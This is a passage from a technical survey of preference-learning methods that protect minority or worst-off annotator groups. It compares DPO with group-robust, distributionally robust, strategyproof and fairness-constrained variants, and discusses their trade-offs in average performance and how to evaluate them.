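| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

Zhao, Ni and colleagues report that PAFO raised minority accuracy on DSP by 43 points over the ordinary model. The ordinary model was 31% accurate for the minority, well below chance, which suggests that it applied the majority's preferences to everyone. Personalization alone accounts for 38 of the points gained. PAFO improves on personalization alone by about 5 points on each dataset, and beats simple upweighting by just under 2. A specialist model for the minority is still 8 to 12 points more accurate for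 that group than PAFO, so avoiding harm to the majority leaves minority users well short of what is possible.

Grouping users by low support rate also puts very different people together. Two users in the bottom 15% may have nothing in common except that few others agree with them, and careless annotators may have equally low support rates.

### Protecting groups that nobody has named

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) considers developers who don't know which group each user belongs to. Minority users have little influence on an average loss, so a model trained to minimize it serves them worse. More of them then leave, which reduces their influence further. The paper shows that this feedback loop can make an initially fair model unfair.

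The same could happen with preference data. If group 2's share in the running example fell from 20% to 10%, A would win 82% of the comparisons instead of 74%, and group 2's loss under DPO would rise from 1.242 to 1.56.

Earlier methods protected every combination of a set of recorded traits, but Hashimoto and colleagues object that it is hard to choose traits that cover the hidden groups. They instead use DRO with an ambiguity set large enough to include every subpopulation above a chosen size. For example, a group that makes up a fifth of the data can't have a higher average loss than the fifth of the data points with the highest loss. Lowering the loss on those points therefore limits the average loss of every group at least that large, whoever is in it. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the method controls the minority's loss at each round of the feedback loop, and report that it made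 minority users more satisfied with a text autocomplete system.

Training on the worst-fitted fifth of preference labels makes a model much more cautious. Suppose there is no minority, and on every prompt everyone prefers the same response 90% of the time. The worst-fitted fifth then contains all the dissenting labels, which are 10% of the data, and an equal number of ordinary ones, so the model learns no preference between the responses. A 95% preference becomes 75%, and a 99% preference becomes 95%. The dissenting labels come from occasions when people chose the response they usually reject, so the protected fifth isn't a group of people.

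Knowing which labels came from the same annotator would reduce this problem. If each person supplied 100 labels, a developer could instead optimize for the fifth of annotators whom the model fits worst. If every annotator prefers the same response 90% of the time, chance alone would give that fifth a dissent rate of about 14%, so the model would still learn a preference of about 86%. In the two-group example, the worst-fitted fifth would be group 2, and the margin would fall to zero, as it does in GR-DPO.

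Protecting too many subpopulations at once can also greatly reduce overall performance, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Annotators who exaggerate

If annotators know that the worst-off group gets more weight, they have a reason to appear worse off than they are. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that MaxMin-RLHF can be manipulated in this way. In their example, two annotators have the following rewards for two options.

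| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, exaggerated | 0 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the lower reward is 0.5 for option a and 0.375 for option b, so the max-min choice is a. If annotator 1 exaggerates, option a appears to give someone a reward of 0. The choice switches to b, which raises annotator 1's true reward to 0.75 and lowers annotator 2's to 0.375. A policy that can randomize reduces this effect but still chooses b 57% of the time. To exaggerate enough, annotator 1 only has to choose b over a 68% of the time instead of 56% and answer other comparisons consistently with that.

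Which misreport benefits a group depends on how the objective measures who is worst off. Under min-max regret, a group gains by claiming a stronger preference than it has. Suppose group 2 in the 90/10 and 10/90 example claimed to prefer B 99% of the time. Without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the policy with the smallest maximum regret would then answer B 68% of the time instead of 50%.

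Under GR-DPO, a group can get more of what it wants by seeming undecided. Suppose group 1 prefers A to B on one prompt and group 2 prefers B to A, while on another prompt both groups prefer C to D 90% of the time. With honest labels, the worst-group solution has a margin of zero between A and B. If group 2 answers the second prompt at random, its loss rises and GR-DPO gives it more weight. The implied preference for B then rises from 50% to 58%, and that for C falls from 90% to 66%. With beta at 0.1 and a reference policy that favours neither response, the model would answer B 96% of the time instead of 50%, and would still answer C more than 99% of the time. Naming the groups in the prompt removes this incentive if the model is flexible enough, because group 2's labels then don't affect the answers that group 1 gets.

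A single annotator can shift the average of a group of five much more than that of a group of a thousand, so the smallest groups are the easiest to manipulate. If annotators report their own group, they can also claim to belong to the one with the most weight.

A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any such method can fall to $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. Their proof uses a theorem from voting theory that every strategyproof rule always follows one fixed person, chooses between two fixed options, or picks at random among rules of these two kinds.

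The result is about average reward, but the example in its proof also applies to max-min objectives. Each of the $k$ annotators has a different favourite worth 1, all of them value the same compromise at almost 1, and every other option is worth almost nothing. The compromise is one of many options, so a rule limited to two fixed options can rarely choose it. Choosing a random annotator's favourite gives each annotator about $1/k$ on average. The worst-off annotator can't do better than the average, so the same limit applies to the lowest reward.

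Their own method is approximately strategyproof and also aims to maximize average reward. It fits a reward to each annotator and takes the median of each coefficient across annotators, with an allowance for estimation error. The most an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator, provided that the policy can adjust each feature independently.

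A median resists exaggeration because making an extreme report more extreme doesn't change it. For the same reason, it doesn't protect an outvoted group. In the two-group example, the median annotator's reward for A is 2.20 higher than for B. This implies a 90% preference for A, which is further from group 2's preferences than DPO's 74%. The guarantee that the method approaches the best average reward as annotators are added also assumes that the median approaches the mean, but the mean difference in this example is 1.32.

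## What robustness costs in average performance

DPO minimizes the average training loss, so no other objective can reach a lower one. In the two-group example, when the prompt doesn't name the group, GR-DPO raises the average loss by 0.120, from 0.573 to 0.693, and lowers group 2's loss by 0.549, from 1.242 to 0.693. When the prompt names the group, both methods reach a loss of 0.325 for both groups, so GR-DPO doesn't raise the average.

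The guarantee that robustness worsens average performance applies only to training loss at the exact minimum. Accuracy on new comparisons can rise or fall, because in practice training stops short of the minimum and may overfit before then.

### Mixing the average with the worst case

Ramesh and colleagues warn that their objective may be too conservative and offer a mixture of the average and the maximum:

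$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, L_g(\pi) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g L_g(\pi)$$

The weights $\mu_g$ are fixed in advance and sum to one, and $\chi$ lies between 0 and 1. If the $\mu_g$ are the groups' shares of the data, setting $\chi$ to 0 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 1 gives GR-DPO. The mixture is also a game in which group $g$ has total weight $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$ and the adversary chooses only $\alpha_g$.

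The next table applies the mixture to the two-group example, with 80% and 20% as the fixed weights.

| Chi | Total weight on group 2 | Implied preference for A | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 74% | 0.573 | 1.242 |
| 0.125 | 0.30 | 66% | 0.588 | 1.012 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 58% | 0.629 | 0.835 |
| 0.375 or more | 0.50 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

As long as the margin is positive, group 2 is the worst off and the adversary gives it all of $\alpha$. The reweighted preference for A is then $0.74 - 0.64\chi$, which reaches 50% when $\chi$ is 0.375. Raising $\chi$ further changes nothing, because a negative margin would make group 1 the worst off and the adversary would give $\alpha$ to group 1 instead.

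The first step in the table lowers the worst-group loss by 0.230 and raises the average by only 0.015, whereas the last step lowers the worst-group loss by 0.142 and raises the average by 0.064. The average rises little at first because it is flat near its own minimum, while group 2's loss is steep there. In general, minimizing the mixture raises the average loss by at most $\chi/(1-\chi)$ for each unit it takes off the worst group's loss. At $\chi = 0.25$, that limit is one third.

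The mixture also handles an extreme case better than GR-DPO. If 1% of the data comes from a group that prefers B by 51 to 49, and everyone else prefers A by 99 to 1, GR-DPO gives a margin of zero. The mixture's margin falls to zero only when $\chi$ reaches about 0.98. At $\chi = 0.5$, the model's implied preference for A is still 74%.

Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the fixed weights could be equal across groups. In the two-group example, this removes the trade-off, because equal weights give a margin of zero at every value of $\chi$. When the groups count equally, the average loss is 0.824 for DPO and 0.693 for GR-DPO, so robustness improves the average. Whether robustness reduces average performance therefore depends on whether the average is taken over comparisons or over groups.

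The drop in average performance also depends on how it is measured. As long as the margin is positive, the model ranks A above B, so its accuracy stays at 74% overall and 10% for group 2. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss both the drop and the benefit from raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.25.

### TPO's comparison on two models

*TPO* compares several robust objectives on the same data and reports both average and worst-group accuracy. It simulates preference comparisons from scores for anger and fear, much as in Xu and colleagues' emotion experiment, except that the response with the higher score always wins. The groups are six clusters of similar texts, each making up between 3% and 40% of the training data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three seeds, when the test data match the training data.

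| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average | Qwen2.5-0.5B, worst group | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 88.75 | 86.19 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.81 | 81.36 | 84.16 | 81.00 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 87.53 | 84.17 |
| Group reweighting alone | 84.90 | 77.27 | 89.03 | 87.02 |
| TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 90.57 | 87.55 |

On Qwen, WDPO trades 2 points of average accuracy for 6 points of worst-group accuracy. Group reweighting lowers the average by the same amount without helping the worst group, while TPO raises worst-group accuracy by 7 points without lowering the average. On Llama, WDPO falls below DPO on both measures. Group reweighting scores slightly above DPO on both, but the gains are close to the variation between seeds. TPO improves both measures.

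Robustness therefore doesn't have to reduce average accuracy, at least in this kind of test. All six clusters follow the same scoring formula, so a model that learned it perfectly would serve every cluster perfectly. The results can't show what happens when groups want opposite things, as in the two-group example, where robustness unavoidably raises average loss.

Dr. DPO complicates the explanation for Qwen. It raised worst-group accuracy by almost 4 points even though it gives less weight to badly fitted comparisons, whereas a worst-case objective gives them more. DPO's worst-group accuracy on that model may simply be unusually low.

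Another part of the experiment suggests that chance in the test data affects the results. One of the shifted tests changes only the proportions of the clusters, from the training shares to equal shares, so accuracy within each cluster, including the worst one, should stay the same apart from sampling error. But on Qwen, WDPO's worst-group accuracy falls from 84.13 to 78.90 and TPO's from 85.12 to 81.65, while DPO's falls only from 77.78 to 76.15. WDPO's advantage over DPO shrinks from 6.4 points to 2.8. The standard deviations between seeds are mostly about 1 point, but they would not include this kind of error if every seed used the same test comparisons.

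WDPO is meant for shifted data, so a loss in average performance on matching data might be acceptable. Across the four shifted tests, WDPO beat DPO on Qwen by 1.4 points in average accuracy and 3.4 points in worst-group accuracy. On Llama, it trailed DPO by 0.8 points in average accuracy and 1.3 points in worst-group accuracy. A developer couldn't tell from these results whether WDPO would do better or worse than DPO on a new model.

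### How strong the DPO baseline is

A robust method can appear to maintain or even improve average performance because the ordinary DPO model it is compared with is poor. *TPO* also tests models with 3 billion parameters, on which DPO's average accuracy was lower than on the smaller models (78.6% versus 86.9% for Qwen, and 85.2% versus 88.8% for Llama). TPO's gains under shift were bigger on the larger model in each family, reaching 5.2 points of average accuracy on Llama. The paper calls this a headroom effect, meaning that a weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement.

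The weaker baselines may instead come from training settings that suit small models better. The comparisons might also differ in difficulty, since the simulation uses responses sampled from the trained models' starting points. In either case, a better-tuned DPO could remove part of the gain.

The same issue arises with the public benchmarks on which Xu and colleagues found large gains for KLDPO. Both papers trained the same three Llama models with DPO on labels from the same reward model, ArmoRM. The next table lists both papers' scores in percent. The 8B KLDPO scores are for a temperature of 0.01.

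| Model and benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, *TPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, instruction following (IFEval) | 48 | 56 | 51.3 |
| 3B, instruction following | 55 | 74 | 61.5 |
| 8B, instruction following | 62 | 75 | 75.4 |
| 1B, mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 3B, mathematics | 8 | 19 | 21.4 |
| 8B, mathematics | 3 | 22 | 19.5 |

On the 8B model, plain DPO in one paper matches KLDPO in the other on instruction following and nearly matches it on mathematics. Measured against this stronger DPO baseline, KLDPO's gains of 13 and 19 points would mostly disappear. On the 3B model, the stronger baseline accounts for the mathematics gain but only about a third of the instruction-following gain.

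Xu and colleagues used prompts from HelpSteer2, while *TPO* used UltraFeedback, and the number of passes through the data may also have differed. KLDPO might have beaten DPO by just as much in *TPO*'s set-up. But the stronger baseline makes it more likely that DPO lowered the 8B model's scores in Xu and colleagues' experiment and that KLDPO largely avoided the drop.

Whether a method raises or lowers a score can depend on the set-up. On the 1B model, Xu and colleagues found that WDPO improved instruction following from 48% to as much as 52%, while *TPO* reports a drop from 51.3% to 47.9%. The four methods in *TPO* averaged between 28.0% (WDPO) and 28.95% (Dr. DPO) over six benchmarks. Scores on ability benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model predicts preferences, since Dr. DPO had the highest average here but the lowest accuracy of any method on the simulated preferences with the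 same size of model.

### When reweighting changes little

Two older results from outside preference learning give reasons to expect neither much benefit nor much cost from reweighting.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied adversaries that may reweight data within a set distance of the observed distribution, as in KLDPO. They showed that ranking models by worst-case error rate gives the same order as ranking them by average error rate, unless the adversary can raise the error rate to 100%. For example, suppose one model misranks 26% of comparisons and another 30%. Every error counts the same, so the adversary can only move weight from correctly ranked comparisons to misranked ones. With a total variation radius of 0.2, the worst-case error rates are 46% and 50%, so the first model is still better.

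Training replaces the error rate with a smooth loss, but Hu and colleagues prove that a fully flexible model with unlimited data still learns the classifier that is best for the observed distribution. KLDPO behaves this way on a single pair of responses, shrinking the margin but never reversing it.

They also show that, for any kind of model, a solution to the reweighted problem is also a solution to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which grows faster on badly fitted examples. For KLDPO at a temperature of 1, the steeper loss is $e^{-m}$ plus a constant, where $m$ is the margin. The loss at a margin of −3 is 2.3 times the loss at a margin of −1 under DPO, and 7.4 times under the steeper loss if the constant is left out. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good because it is sensitive to outliers. They recommend assuming more about how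 the data may shift. Assuming known groups is one way to do this, and it can change which response a model prefers.

The other result also covers methods with known groups. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) considers models with more parameters than training examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on the average loss.) The paper proves that if training with a squared loss continues until the model fits every example perfectly, the final model does not depend on how the examples were weighted.

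For a linear model, each training step moves the parameters by a combination of the examples' feature vectors. The weights change how much each vector contributes but can't add a new direction. If no feature vector is a combination of the others, exactly one set of parameters that such steps can reach fits every example. Ordinary training, inverse-size weighting and group DRO therefore all end there. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five of one digit and one of another. They extended the result approximately to very wide neural networks and to classification, and showed that regularization doesn't help unless it is strong enough to clearly worsen the fit to the training data.

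The result applies directly to GR-IPO for log-linear policies, because IPO uses a squared loss and its margin is linear in the parameters. If every comparison can reach its target margin of one half, GR-IPO and IPO eventually learn the same policy.

The weights still affect how quickly the error on each comparison shrinks. Suppose two comparisons have orthogonal feature differences of equal length, and training with equal weights runs until each has 37% of its initial error left. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same amount of training leaves 17% of the error on the first and 82% on the second. After fifty times as much training, both errors are practically zero under either weighting.

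Preference training often avoids the conditions of this theorem. *TPO* used a single pass through the data in its benchmark experiments, and Xu and colleagues used about two, so training may have stopped while the weights still mattered. Strong regularization, which Sagawa and colleagues found necessary for group DRO, has a similar effect.

Disagreement between annotators is a more fundamental exception, because no parameters can give two opposite labels on the same pair a margin of one half each. The model has to compromise, and the loss weights determine how. Reweighting should therefore have its most lasting effect, and the drop in average performance should be hardest to avoid, when groups give opposite answers to prompts that don't reveal the group. If groups are merely hard to learn, a large model trained for long enough may reach the same solution whatever the weights.

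DUCB-OGD improved performance on the worst data source without lowering the average, which partly supports the more hopeful view that robustness need not reduce average performance. However, its data sources were types of task, and training was finite.

### Measuring the worst group

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of six groups, and each group has 100 test comparisons. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 points, so the lowest of the six will average about 75%. With 1,000 comparisons per group, it will average about 78%. A method tested on more data, or with fewer groups, can therefore seem fairer than another that is equally fair.

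A confidence interval for worst-group accuracy has to allow for every group that could have come out lowest. With six groups, a simple correction widens each 95% interval from ±1.96 to ±2.64 standard errors. The corrected interval is ±11 points with 100 comparisons per group, and narrowing it to ±3 takes about 1,240 per group. Alternatively, a developer can use half of the held-out data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. If each annotator supplied many labels, resampling should draw whole annotators rather than individual labels, because one person's labels tend to resemble each other.

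When two methods have different worst groups, readers need the full list of group scores, not just the two minimums, to see which groups gained and which lost. Testing both methods on the same comparisons removes some of the noise from the differences between their scores.

Comparisons of average performance should also account for tuning. The search ranges in *TPO* allow 640 combinations of settings for the full method, whereas its DPO baseline used a fixed learning rate and a beta of 0.1. Picking the best settings on validation data favours the method with more combinations to choose from. *TPO* also selected settings by average accuracy, which will tend to favour versions of a robust method that lose little of it. Selecting by worst-group accuracy could produce different results for the same method.

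A single setting also can't show whether a method has improved the trade-off or just chosen another point on it. On the two-group prompt, KLDPO at a temperature of 1 has an average loss of 0.601 and a worst-group loss of 0.936. Stopping DPO when its implied preference for A reaches 63% gives the same two losses, because every objective that learns one margin for this prompt lies on the same curve of average and worst-group loss. To show an improvement on a full dataset, a method has to do better for the worst group than DPO at the same average performance, with beta and training length allowed to vary for both.

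When a language model is used as a judge, its own preferences affect the scores. If the judge scores A higher, any move towards B will count as a drop in performance, even if the policy now serves group 2 better. Developers can ask the judge to apply a group's criteria, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with GPT-4, but this works best for simple criteria such as brevity. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that simulated preference labels are more accurate for some people than for others. If the judge simulates some people's preferences badly, those people may appear well served when they aren't. Held-out labels from the people themselves avoid this problem.

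### Tests with real annotators

PRISM and Community Alignment are preference datasets that record who made each choice. Imai and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each with ordinary DPO and compared annotators by level of education. They calculated a micro average, which weights every comparison equally, and a macro average, which weights every subgroup equally. Education groups with few comparisons tended to have smaller margins than either average. The micro average barely reflected this because those groups contributed so little to it.

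In the paper that introduced it, MixDPO raised subgroup margins on PRISM with little change in the micro average. Evidence of this kind could show that a method improves robustness without lowering average performance, but this result has two weaknesses. First, a test set had 425 comparisons, so a subgroup with 5% of them had only about 21. Second, the score was the mean difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. Doubling every difference would double a positive mean without changing the ranking of any pair, and would raise the loss for annotators whose preferences the model already ranks wrongly.

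Real labels are also less stable than simulated ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator, on different occasions, gave the same response from the same model to the same prompt scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only inconsistent ratings, so we can't infer from the count how common they are. But a group whose members often change their minds will have low measured accuracy under any model, so a method that can't raise it hasn't necessarily failed.

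Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on PRISM with a limit on differences between demographic groups. One version, called demographic parity, requires the average implied probability of the recorded labels to be nearly equal across groups. They then used the reward models to choose answers on BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on stereotypes. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8. Accuracy on questions with a clear answer rose from 83.2% to 83.9%, while accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. Across three models and three kinds of limit, the change in accuracy on the clear questions ranged from −1.9 to +1.0 points.

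These small changes don't measure how much the fairness limit lowers performance, because the baseline was the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without the limit. BBQ also doesn't test whether the reward model predicts the choices of any group of PRISM's annotators.

Requiring equality can lower average performance more than protecting the worst-off group does. In the earlier example, two groups both lean towards A, one by 55 to 45 and the other by 90 to 10. Under exact demographic parity, the model must have no preference, because any preference for A would fit the second group better than the first. GR-DPO would still learn a 55% preference for A. Choi and colleagues allow some difference between groups, which reduces this effect. As with other group methods, their guarantee is weakest when the smallest group has little data.

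Ding and colleagues report separate results for the average, the worst-served 10% of people, and a group that the developer has chosen to prioritize. The 10% figure needs no demographic labels but, like the lowest group score, it makes performance look worse than it is because it selects the lowest scores. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), chooses whose preferences to ask about instead of reweighting the loss. It starts with labels simulated by a language model, then collects true labels for the comparisons where they should help most, giving extra priority to people whom the simulation serves badly. Adjusting that priority improves one figure but worsens another.

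With true labels for 20% of comparisons, WAPA made the training labels more accurate on all three measures. When it prioritized the chosen group and badly served people, policies trained on the resulting labels closed 75 to 86% of the average gap between training on simulated labels alone and on true labels alone. Better data can therefore help both the worst off and the average, whereas reweighting can only redistribute the influence of existing data. The people in the policy experiments were synthetic, so their "true" labels were also synthetic.

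None of these evaluations compares GR-DPO, KLDPO or WDPO with a well-tuned DPO on held-out choices from real groups that disagree. The loss in average performance from these methods is therefore still unknown in the case that most motivates them.

Some costs don't appear in preference accuracy. In their study of 13 US demographic groups, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues also measured changes in style and factual accuracy for all 52 combinations of model and group. Supervised fine-tuning on a group's answers made models less indirect in every combination, while DPO did so in 48%. DPO lowered a measure of how the model handles the user's framing in 65% of combinations, compared with 6% for supervised fine-tuning. Because DPO reduced indirectness in only about half the combinations, the average change across groups could be near zero even if the model's manner had changed noticeably for many of them.
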